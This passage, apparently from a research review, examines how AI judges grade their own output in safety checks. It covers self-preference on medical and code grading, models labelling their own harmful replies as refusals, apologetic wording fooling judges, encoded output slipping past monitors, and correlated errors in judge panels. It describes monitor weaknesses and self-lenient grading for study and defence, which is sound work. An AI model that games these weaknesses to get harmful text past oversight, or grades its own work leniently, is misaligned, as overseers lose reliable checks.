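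GPT-5's answers were still clearly better than those of the models in its comparison group. A closer check used only criteria that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. On these, GPT-5 was 1.30 to 1.46 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answer as the other model's. Each comparison covered more than 7,000 criteria, so this effect is better established than GPT-5's much larger ratio on code.

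The ratios also depend on the reference. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five models whose votes set it, so some of that model's own mistakes were counted as correct. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other ten ratios moved by 0.02 or less. The corrected reference still relies only on models, which may overlook the same dangers.

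Pombal and colleagues also calculated how far each judge shifted the models' total scores. They subtracted the reference score from the judge's score for each model, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models. On this measure, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6.

Subtracting the average doesn't fully remove general leniency. Suppose a judge wrongly passes half of every model's failures. A model that should score 40 points gains 30, while one that should score 70 gains only 15, so the judge appears to favor the weaker model. Gemma 3 4B passed about half of all failures and was one of the weaker models, so this effect may account for some of its 10.9 points. It can't account for all of them, because Gemma added less than 2 points to the two Llama models, whose answers were even weaker.

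The same effect works in the opposite direction for GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest reference score, so a generally lenient judge would tend to underrate it relative to the other models, and nine of the other eleven judges did. GPT-5's bonus for itself is therefore stronger evidence of self-specific leniency than Gemma's, even though it is smaller.

The criteria closest to a safety check are those that penalise a fault and those about emergency referrals. Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference was stronger on these criteria by fitting a regression to about 212,000 verdicts from 400 conversations. They estimated the factor by which a judge's odds of wrongly passing a failure rise when the judge wrote the answer. This factor was 1.08 times as large for criteria that penalise a fault as for ordinary criteria, and 2.15 times as large for criteria about emergency referrals.

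Suppose a judge shows no self-preference on ordinary criteria and wrongly passes 10 percent of other models' failures. A factor of 1.08 would raise the rate for its own failures to about 10.7 percent, a tiny increase. A factor of 2.15 would raise it to about 19 percent, which would matter in practice because the judge could approve an answer that should have sent a patient to emergency care but didn't. However, the 95 percent interval for the larger factor runs from about 1.2 to 3.9, and Pombal and colleagues warn that their method makes such intervals slightly too narrow.

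### Refusals and counselling replies

A judge can also assess whether a model refused a harmful request, which is closer to a safety filter's task. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to ten models and to a modified version of each meant to refuse less. They then asked each model to classify its own replies as refusals or non-refusals, and compared these labels with ChatGPT-5's.

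The small open model SmolLM2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 counted nearly all replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not. Qwen3 also reported perfect or nearly perfect refusal, which ChatGPT-5's verdicts did not support. A safety filter that relied on these verdicts would let through replies that complied with harmful requests. Several models made the opposite mistake with the modified versions' replies, counting fewer refusals than ChatGPT-5 did.

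These errors don't establish that a model is more lenient toward its own text. A judge that labels nearly every reply a refusal may do so regardless of who wrote the reply, and Agnihotri and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety. A small model might try to answer a dangerous question and produce nothing usable, and that reply would pose little threat even though it isn't a refusal.

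The outside judge was checked against only a small set of human labels. Two people labelled all 20 systems' replies to 10 prompts, five of them harmful, and agreed on 195 of the 200 replies. ChatGPT-5's results correlated at about 0.98 with the human labels, compared with about 0.79 for GLM-4. However, the researchers calculated these correlations from each system's total refusals and non-refusals, so a judge that missed one refusal and wrongly counted another would still have the right total. The five harmful prompts also cover very few kinds of harm.

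*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of favouritism in harm verdicts, although it tested for favouritism toward a model's family rather than toward its own text. The study simulated counselling conversations in which eight language models played the counsellor. GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in the counsellors' replies from 1 to 5, with 2 or more counting as harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also judged the same replies.

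The two judges agreed on 60.3 percent of the replies by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which belongs to the first judge's family, and on 61.9 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to the second's. Lee and colleagues expected family bias to raise agreement on GPT-3.5. Agreement on its replies was slightly lower, so they concluded that the pattern was absent.

The prediction is doubtful because Gemini would not be expected to share any leniency GPT-4o-mini had toward GPT-3.5, so the bias should usually reduce agreement. Each judge also had one counsellor from its own model family. If both judges favoured their own family equally, the two agreement rates could still be nearly the same.

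Weak agreement between the judges further limits the result. They disagreed on about 230 of GPT-3.5's 579 replies, but the agreement rate doesn't show which judge was more lenient on those replies. Agreement on replies from the other six counsellors ranged from 40.6 to 57.1 percent. Two judges that each called 80 percent of replies harmful at random would agree 68 percent of the time, so chance agreement can be higher than the 50 percent Lee and colleagues assume.

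A separate check against two human experts on 100 dialogues was more favourable to GPT-4o-mini. The model caught between 91.5 and 95.2 percent of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful, depending on whose labels served as the reference. Its agreement with the experts beyond chance was only fair, with kappa values between 0.33 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lee and colleagues did not break these results down by counsellor, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o-mini missed more harm in replies by the related model.

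### Safe-sounding wording

Judges may also pass harmful text because it sounds safe. Models often refuse dangerous requests with an apology, so a judge may treat an apology as a sign of safety. It would then be lenient toward any text with apologetic wording, including its own.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with eleven judges and 576 prompts in five areas, including misinformation and self-harm. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that "chemtrails" are real, and the model writes them. The researchers made a second version in which the same tweets follow an apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot respond. Both versions spread the same misinformation, so a judge asked which is safer should declare a tie.

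Most judges preferred the apologetic version. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured the preference as the percentage of comparisons that this version won minus the percentage it lost. For GPT-4 Turbo, the paper reports 98 percent in the text but 97 percent in the results table. The figure was 83 percent for GPT-4o and 46 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet. Command R Plus showed almost no preference, and Command R disfavoured the apology by 49 percent. Both Command models come from Cohere, the researchers' employer.

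The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test. The judges compared replies from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's replies. That model's win rate changed by at most 15 percentage points, though it changed by more than 2 points for nine of the eleven judges. When two replies are nearly identical, a judge has little except the apology to distinguish them. All the judges are now old models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

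A judge that is more lenient toward safe-sounding wording can appear to favor its own text if it uses such wording more often than other models do. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30 percent of harmful replies that contain an apology and 10 percent of those that don't, regardless of who wrote them. If 80 percent of its own harmful replies contain an apology, it wrongly passes 26 percent of them. If only 20 percent of other models' harmful replies contain one, it wrongly passes 14 percent of those. The judge would seem almost twice as lenient toward its own text even though authorship had no effect on its verdicts.

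In the refusal study, Agnihotri and colleagues report that judges often struggled with replies that began with a caution and then gave substantive guidance. A simple text-matching rule also counted too many refusals, because it matched standard disclaimers in harmless answers. The rule had written none of the replies, so self-preference can't explain its errors. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 may have made the same mistake when they counted their own replies as refusals.

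On HealthBench, a judge might likewise accept a general caution, such as advice to consult a doctor, in place of a clear instruction to call an ambulance. If GPT-5 includes more of these cautions than other models, they could account for part of its leniency toward its own answers. Researchers could check by adding the same caution to different models' answers, or removing it, and having the judge regrade them.

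### What self-checks can catch

A judge can be biased toward its own text and still catch most of the harm in it. In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), an early case for self-checking, Phute and colleagues placed a model's reply in a new prompt and asked a language model whether the reply was harmful. They report that this reduced the success rate of attacks to almost zero with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

That result measures how much harm a check catches overall, but a judge could catch nearly all obviously harmful replies and still be more lenient toward its own borderline ones. The reply also appeared in a new prompt, whereas Khullar and colleagues found their strongest effects when the material appeared as the judge's own earlier output.

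On HealthBench, as on code, the ratio poorly predicts how many failures a judge misses. GPT-5 had the highest ratio but wrongly passed only 8.3 percent of its own failures, while Gemma 3 27B passed 34.5 percent of unrelated models' failures. If Gemma were equally lenient toward GPT-5's answers, using it instead of GPT-5 would roughly quadruple the missed failures.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) studied self-checks more recently in *The Personalization Mirage*, though they looked at unsupported claims about users rather than harm. They gave twelve models three facts about an invented person and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A model told only that someone is a software engineer might write that they live in a minimalist apartment. Each model then listed the claims in its own response and marked those that rested on a stereotype or had no basis.

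Claude Opus 4.7, the outside judge, assessed 143,616 claims. On a sample of 400, it agreed with a human annotator 95 percent of the time about whether a claim was unsupported. Its judgments are therefore better tested than ChatGPT-5's refusal labels, although it was not independent when it judged Claude Opus 4.6, one of the twelve models.

Some models marked far fewer of their own claims as unsupported than Opus did when it graded them. Qwen3-8B marked 13.0 percent of its claims, compared with Opus's 48.7 percent, and GPT-4o-mini marked 20.1 percent, compared with 45.1 percent. But seven of the twelve models marked more of their own claims than Opus did. Kimi-K2.5, for example, marked 58.2 percent, compared with Opus's 43.1 percent. The study doesn't show how these models would have judged another model's claims, so the differences may reflect how lenient or strict each model is with any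 text, including its own.

Among the twelve models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to have more of them according to Opus (rank correlation −0.60, 95 percent interval −0.90 to +0.06). The interval is wide enough that the true relationship could be strong or absent. The result also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, two of the weaker models. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published percentages is only −0.33.

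Self-audits were more useful for comparing responses by the same model. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's own count of unsupported claims could identify the responses in which Opus found more such claims than usual for that model. The AUROC ranged from 0.58, only slightly better than guessing, to 0.83, and was above 0.75 for nine of the twelve models. Most models' counts could therefore help a developer decide which responses to check first, even when the totals were far too low or too high.

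## Encoded and borderline output and a test for leniency

Encoded output is text that a judge must decode before it can assess the meaning. A judge that passes harmful encoded output may have failed to decode it, or may have decoded it and been too lenient. The miss rate doesn't show which happened, but the remedies differ. A judge that can't decode the text needs more information or ability, while a lenient judge needs a stricter threshold or a replacement.

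### Separating reading from leniency

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, measures the two problems separately. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains it with a memory test in which a person answers "old" when a face feels familiar enough to exceed a threshold called the criterion. Similarly, a judge can be thought of as flagging a text when the evidence of harm it gets from the text exceeds its criterion.

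Two rates are needed. $H$ is the share of harmful items that the judge flags, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and $F$ is the false alarm rate. Sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2},$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A judge that flags harmful and harmless items equally often has a $d'$ of 0. A positive $c$ means that the judge flags too little, and a negative $c$ that it flags too much. The table shows three invented judges.

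| Judge | $H$ | $F$ | Miss rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.75 | 0.03 | 25% | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| Unable to read | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

The lenient judge separates harmful from harmless texts as well as the balanced judge does, but it needs more evidence before it flags one. The judge that can't read the texts has no bias in either direction but can barely tell harmful from harmless. Based on miss rates alone, these two judges would appear to have the same fault to different degrees.

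Average accuracy also mixes ability with bias. In an example from Wixted, one person recognises 84 percent of old faces and wrongly accepts 16 percent of new ones, while another recognises 98 percent and wrongly accepts 50 percent. Their average accuracies are 84 and 74 percent, but $d'$ is about 2 for both.

A test with only harmful texts can't supply $F$, so it can't separate the two problems. A smaller difficulty is that $z$ is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of flagged items and 1 to the total. A judge that flags 50 of 50 harmful texts then has an $H$ of 50.5/51, or 0.99.

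Language models sometimes change their criterion without a clear change in sensitivity. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 judges assess answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. With an explanation, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average, but they also rejected fewer correct answers. On the scale used here, $c$ rose by 0.39 to 0.45, while the average change in $d'$ was too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so it did not reflect most of the new leniency. The judges were assessing correctness, but a safety judge could change in the same way.

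### When the two numbers mislead

Partial decoding can look like leniency. Suppose the balanced judge decodes only part of each encoded text, so that harmful texts seem milder while harmless ones seem the same. Its threshold hasn't moved and $F$ is still 0.10, but $H$ falls to 0.59. The formulas then give a $d'$ of 1.51 and a $c$ of 0.53, which is almost as high as the lenient judge's $c$.

*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, uses a visual illusion in which small tails make a line look longer or shorter to demonstrate the general problem. The simulated observers always used the same cut-off for calling a line long, and only the perceived length changed. The measured criterion $c$ still changed, while $d'$ did not. A higher $c$ therefore shows that a judge flags less than it should, but not whether it perceives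 less harm or requires more harm before flagging.

Leniency that mainly benefits bad work also lowers $d'$, so a fall in $d'$ does not always mean that the grader failed to read the output. The self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured on patches mainly benefited bad ones, and it lowered AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 although nothing was encoded. If the ratings followed two normal distributions with equal variance, this corresponds to a fall in $d'$ from about 3.3 to 1.7.

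A model may also decode a text correctly but fail to act on its meaning. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching topics, in plain and encoded form. In plain form, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92 percent of the harmful requests and 10 percent of the harmless ones. In encoded form, it refused 99 percent of both, so its $d'$ was zero. A test with only harmful requests would have shown this as an improvement in safety. In a separate check, all four models could decode 88 to 98 percent of the texts.

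Zhang and colleagues also put the unencoded requests inside the prompt that accompanied the encoded ones. Llama then refused 83 percent of the harmless requests, so it was reacting mostly to the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B refused 12 percent, about as many as without the prompt, but 33 percent when the requests were encoded. Mistral 7B refused every request in a different encoding, which it could not decode at all. These models were deciding whether to answer requests, not grading their own outputs, but a judge that flags every encoded text could likewise be reacting to the prompt, reacting to the encoding, or failing to decode the text.

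### Why borderline text is the most affected

On a scale where harmless texts average 0 and harmful ones average 2.56, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, the balanced judge's threshold is 1.28 and the lenient judge's is 1.88. The two judges disagree only about texts between those values, which are 15 of every 100 harmful texts and 7 of every 100 harmless ones.

The choice of test items therefore determines how much leniency a test can detect. If the harmful texts are flagrant and average 4 on this scale, the higher threshold raises the miss rate only from 0.3 to 1.7 percent. If they are borderline and average 1.58, it raises the miss rate from 38 to 62 percent. A judge could pass a safety test made up of flagrant examples and still miss much of the borderline harmful text.

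Encoding can turn flagrant text into borderline text. In the partial decoding example, where $H$ fell to 0.59, the judge misses 41 percent of harmful texts. Raising its threshold to the lenient judge's level would increase that to 64 percent. This 23-point increase is larger than the 15-point increase on plain text, so the harms from leniency and poor reading don't simply add up.

The apology experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant fits this account, because the apology had much more influence when two texts were equally safe. But the order of the texts, which is also irrelevant, often mattered more when they came from different models, and for Claude 3 Haiku the effect rose from 11 to 29 points. The researchers suggest that judges easily detect nearly identical texts and declare a tie.

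Borderline text is also where people disagree most. If only one person supplied the reference labels, some of that person's severity would appear as leniency in the judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had three annotators label each of their 2,303 pairs and used the majority vote. Researchers could also use how much annotators disagree to decide which texts count as borderline.

### A full test

A full test would use harmful and harmless texts by the generator and by a second model, with many borderline cases from each model. Each text would appear in plain and encoded versions. People would label the plain version, so their labels wouldn't depend on decoding. The generator and an independent judge would then grade both versions. The second model should be unrelated to both judges, since the independent judge might otherwise favour a related model's text.

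Researchers would score decoding in a separate run by asking each judge to restate the text and checking whether the meaning matches. Zhang and colleagues found that a rule requiring an exact match rejected restatements that were nearly word for word. They also found that their records didn't distinguish texts a model couldn't decode from texts for which decoding hadn't been measured. The check should cover harmless texts as well as harmful ones, because a judge may decode one group better.

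The judge should also name the harm when it flags a text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether reviewers notice outdated rules in documents, counts a fault as caught only if the reviewer names the right clause for the right reason. Under an equivalent rule here, a judge would get no credit for flagging a text only because it looks strange.

Let $c(J,J)$ be the generator's criterion when it judges its own encoded texts, and $c(J,R)$ its criterion for the second model's. Let $c(I,J)$ and $c(I,R)$ be the independent judge's criteria for the same two sets. Self-specific leniency on encoded text is then

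$$S_{\text{enc}}=\big[c(J,J)-c(J,R)\big]-\big[c(I,J)-c(I,R)\big].$$

The difference in the first bracket removes the generator's general severity. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that also makes the generator's texts look safer to other judges, such as milder wording. Researchers would calculate $S_{\text{plain}}$ the same way, and $S_{\text{enc}}-S_{\text{plain}}$ would measure how encoding changes the bias. The criteria in this table are invented.

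| Form | $c(J,J)$ | $c(J,R)$ | $c(I,J)$ | $c(I,R)$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Encoded | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Self-specific leniency falls from 0.40 to 0.25 with encoding, even though the generator's criterion for its own texts rises from 0.60 to 0.80. That rise alone is not evidence of greater self-specific leniency, because the generator's criterion for the second model's texts and both of the independent judge's criteria also rise.

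This comparison works only if both judges can decode both sets of texts about equally well. If the generator decodes its own texts better than the second model's, the first bracket will partly reflect that difference in decoding. Researchers would therefore report $d'$ and decoding accuracy for each cell and repeat the analysis on texts that both judges decoded.

The test would also have to be large. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts in each cell and error rates like the balanced judge's, the 95 percent interval for $S$ would extend about 0.5 in each direction, so a true value of 0.25 would be indistinguishable from zero. With 1,000 of each, the interval would extend about 0.15 in each direction. These figures assume the four criteria are independent, and having both judges grade the same texts could narrow the interval somewhat.

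Searches have found no study that ran this whole test, although the most recent search covered only preprints posted since June 2025. That search found two studies that came close. Zhang and colleagues compared harmful and harmless text in both forms, but measured refusals. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested judges on their own answers, but asked them which of two answers was better. It is therefore unknown whether judges show self-specific leniency toward harmful encoded output.

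### Controls for severity and context

*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), a study of psychological safety, shows how much correcting for severity can matter. In it, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 3,000 chatbot messages from the same three providers' models on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini scored messages from its own family 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. But it gave high scores to all three families, averaging 4.56 overall, while GPT averaged 4.05 and Claude 3.67.

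The published averages imply that Gemini also scored the other families' messages about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, so only about 0.43 of its 0.99 points is specific to its own family. Claude scored its own family's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, which Keeman and Keeman describe as mild self-criticism. But it scored the other families' messages about 0.89 points lower, so it was about 0.77 points more generous to its own family than its scores for the other families would predict.

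These corrected figures don't establish that Claude favours itself. Messages from the GPT and Claude families averaged about 4.4 out of 5, which left the judges little room to disagree about them. Claude's messages may also have deserved their higher scores. The only human reference was one psychologist, who rated a small part of the messages. Keeman and Keeman were also promoting their own judge.

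The instructions and settings have to stay the same in every cell because they can also move the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. As the prompts became more specific, average $c$ for refusals fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, changed both sensitivity and criterion in three models.

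### What each cause predicts

The predictions in this table are inferences from the causes covered earlier, not findings. They assume that both models' texts use the same encoding, so that the encoding doesn't reveal which model wrote a text.

| Possible cause | Encoded text in a fresh context | Encoded text in the original conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | $S$ falls, because encoding hides the wording | $S$ falls |
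| Recognition from style | $S$ falls | $S$ may remain, because the conversation identifies the author |
| Self-attribution from the layout | No effect, because the layout gives no cue | $S$ remains |
| The same misunderstanding when writing and judging | $S$ remains | $S$ remains |
| Failure to decode | $d'$ falls for both models' texts | $d'$ recovers if the conversation helps with decoding |

The most informative result would be an $S$ close to zero in a fresh context and clearly positive in the original conversation, with good decoding in both. Familiar wording couldn't explain that difference, since the text would be the same. If $S$ stayed high in a fresh context, the judge might have repeated a misunderstanding about the harm, or some trace of its style might have survived.

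Encoding may also hide style only temporarily. A judge that writes out the decoded text before its verdict has the familiar wording in its context again, and a judge that decodes internally might recover that wording too. Measuring the perplexity of the encoded text would show whether it was still more familiar to the generator, but not whether the generator reconstructed the familiar version internally.

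### Fresh or shared context

A fresh context removes the cue behind self-attribution bias, but it may also remove information that the judge needs to decode the text. In the invented examples above, the lenient judge misses 25 percent of harmful texts, while the judge that can't read them misses 40 percent and raises far more false alarms, so removing the bias this way would make the check worse.

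Khullar and colleagues point to a compromise, which is to move the transcript and the action into a new context, so that the judge keeps the information but reads it as material from a user. The transcript may still reveal who wrote the text, and it may include the generator's explanation of what it was doing. Cai and colleagues found with images that a plausible explanation alone can make judges accept more.

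Researchers could separate these effects by showing a judge the same text in four ways: alone, with neutral information for decoding, with the whole transcript copied into a user's message, and in the original conversation. An improvement in $d'$ with the decoding information would show that the judge had lacked it. A rise in $c$ between the copied transcript and the original conversation would suggest that the layout caused it, because the words are the same. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses a similar design for medical agents. Judges first see only the agent's tool calls, then also the replies from the patient records, and finally the agent's reasoning.

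A fresh judge may not use the information it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a safety verdict when the context conflicted with their prior view. A judge that classifies an encoded text as harmless nonsense might therefore keep that verdict even after being told how to decode the text.

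## Judges from other models and panels of judges

A fresh context changes what the judge sees, but the same model still grades the output. A developer can instead use one or more other models as judges. This removes self-preference in the strict sense, because no model grades its own output, but it reduces mistakes only as far as the new judges err on different items from the original judge.

Suppose two judges each miss 20 percent of harmful items, and an item gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the harmful items. If they miss exactly the same items, both miss 20 percent, and the second judge adds nothing. More generally, if each judge has a miss rate of $m$ and their errors have a correlation of $\varphi$, the share that both miss is

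$$m^2+\varphi\,m(1-m).$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families. At a correlation of 0.4, the two judges in the example would both miss 10.4 percent of harmful items. A judge from outside the generator's family therefore doesn't necessarily make independent errors. It may also favour certain models' outputs.

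### Preference within model families

A judge may overrate other models from its own family, such as smaller or older models from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to separate this bias from differences in quality. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then rated the answers. Three trained annotators also rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. The paper's regression estimates one bonus for a judge's own answers and a separate bonus for answers from other models in its family.

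Among answers with the same human rating, Claude and GPT judges scored those from related models higher than those from other families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Spiliopoulou and colleagues say that many of these effects may appear small, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a small bonus could change the ranking of two strong models. The family bias remained when they replaced the human ratings with ratings by models from an outside family.

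The control depends on the accuracy of the human ratings. The annotators' agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same rating 81 percent of the time. If a model family shares a style that its judges rate higher than people do, the regression counts that difference as family bias. The researchers also left out potentially harmful requests, so the result applies only to judgments of quality.

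Pombal and colleagues controlled for output quality using verdicts checked by a program on IFEval and LiveCodeBench, and using their five-model vote on HealthBench. For seven of the twelve judges, the table shows the family version of their overestimation ratio, which excludes the judge's own outputs.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
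| GPT-oss-120B | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.07 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |

All seven judges favoured their relatives on code, but three were stricter toward them on medical answers. The two OpenAI models were each other's only relatives in the study, so their ratios can be converted directly into rates. GPT-5 wrongly passed about 22 percent of GPT-oss-120B's failed tests, compared with 1.9 percent for unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30 percent of GPT-5's. A developer who replaced GPT-5 with GPT-oss-120B as the judge of GPT-5's code would reduce wrong passes only from 38 to about 30 percent.

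GPT-oss-120B passed only 19.9 percent of its own failures, so it was more lenient toward its relative, GPT-5, than toward itself, probably because GPT-5's failures are harder to spot. A program can establish that a test failed, but the family ratio doesn't correct for that difference in difficulty.

Awuni and colleagues controlled for answer quality by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four model families each compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts. Each comparison divided one point of support between two answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0 percent of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points.

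Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families gives a difference of 16.0 points, but much of that difference arises because Qwen's answers were the strongest. The same comparison gives −0.4 points for Yi, whose answers were the weakest, even though the Yi judge supported them 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The corrected method, which uses this comparison with the other judges, gives a lift of 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. All four families' lifts were statistically significant.

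As a further check, adding human verdicts to the regression barely changed the family coefficient, from 0.370 to 0.382, on 248 pairs where two annotators agreed. But the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs in all, so the check could have missed small differences in quality.

### Similar models and shared training data

Models from different developers can also resemble one another. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models that behave similarly to them. Quality matters a great deal in this test because the judged models varied so widely. Gemma 2 27B, for example, judged models ranging from a SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. The similarity measure corrects for accuracy, so two models don't count as similar just because both answer most questions correctly. But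 showing that a similar model's high score is undeserved also requires a comparison between equally accurate models.

Training data can also pass on a preference. Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favoured their own students, especially when the students were small and on certain types of question. If two judges compare the same pair of students and each prefers its own, quality alone can't explain both preferences, because the students can't both be better. Li and colleagues warn that this bias is hard to detect, especially on subjective questions.

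A judge from another company can favor the generator's style if the generator was trained on the judge's outputs. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for an outsider to check.

Similar models also tend to make the same mistakes, even when no favouritism is involved. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Models from the same developer, or built on the same base architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, which makes it harder to choose a judge because the most capable candidates tend to make the most similar errors.

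Switching to a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models", which are cheaper and faster graders. In one comparison, the language models also made nearly all of a decision model's confident errors. Possible causes listed in the study include shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't show which are responsible.

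### From one judge to a panel

Panels became popular as a way to limit any one model's bias. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single large judge, such as GPT-4, with several smaller models from separate families. Across six datasets, their panel outperformed a single large judge, was less biased toward its own members and cost less than a seventh as much.

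Pombal and colleagues tested a newer committee of Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which decided by majority vote. The table compares the overestimation ratio for each member's own code when that member judged it alone and when the committee voted.

| Generator of the code | Ratio when it judged alone | Ratio when the committee voted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
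| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The ratio fell significantly for every generator except Qwen3 235B. On IFEval, none of the changes was significant. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a committee reduces self-preference but does not eliminate it.

GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 probably isn't all due to self-preference. GPT-5 had one of the committee's five votes, so the committee could wrongly pass one of GPT-5's failures only if at least two other models also passed it. Those failures may have been hard for every judge to notice. The low ratios for Gemma and Llama fit this explanation, because they mean the committee caught those two models' failures more easily than it caught other models' failures.

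Shared errors also limited the committee. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every generator had failed, so the right verdict was always "fail". The judges still agreed with each other more than chance would predict, which means they tended to pass the same failures by mistake.

The paper credits the improvement mainly to including accurate judges, and to a lesser extent to mixing model families. The analysis behind this claim covers all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges, but it uses the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the committee's vote. Committees with more accurate members actually had higher average ratios. The analysis therefore doesn't show which combinations of judges reduce the bias most.

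### Juries on safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested panels on harm verdicts by combining their safety judges into three juries that decided by majority vote. One jury had the larger model or models from each family, and another had the smaller ones. The third, called "Strong", had only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers chose these three because they agreed well with people, were robust to irrelevant features of the text, and had biases in opposite directions.

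The juries agreed with human annotators on 70 to 71 percent of pairs, compared with 62 to 71 percent for single judges. The best single judge, Llama 3 70B, did as well as the best jury. Voting can also override one member's expertise. On sexually explicit content, Mistral Large agreed with people 73 percent of the time, but the jury of larger models that included it agreed only 63 percent of the time.

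The Strong jury was the least affected by irrelevant features, though apologetic wording and the order of the texts still influenced it. Command R Plus did not favour apologetic wording when judging separately, but Llama and Claude both did, so the jury may have kept this bias because the two could outvote it.

The researchers chose the Strong jury using the same tests they then evaluated it on, so its advantage may be smaller on new material. The juries also picked the safer of two texts, whereas a safety filter has to decide whether to block a single text. A jury that ranks texts well may still set its threshold for blocking too high.

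### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli estimated how much information a panel's votes contain. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\varphi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}.$$

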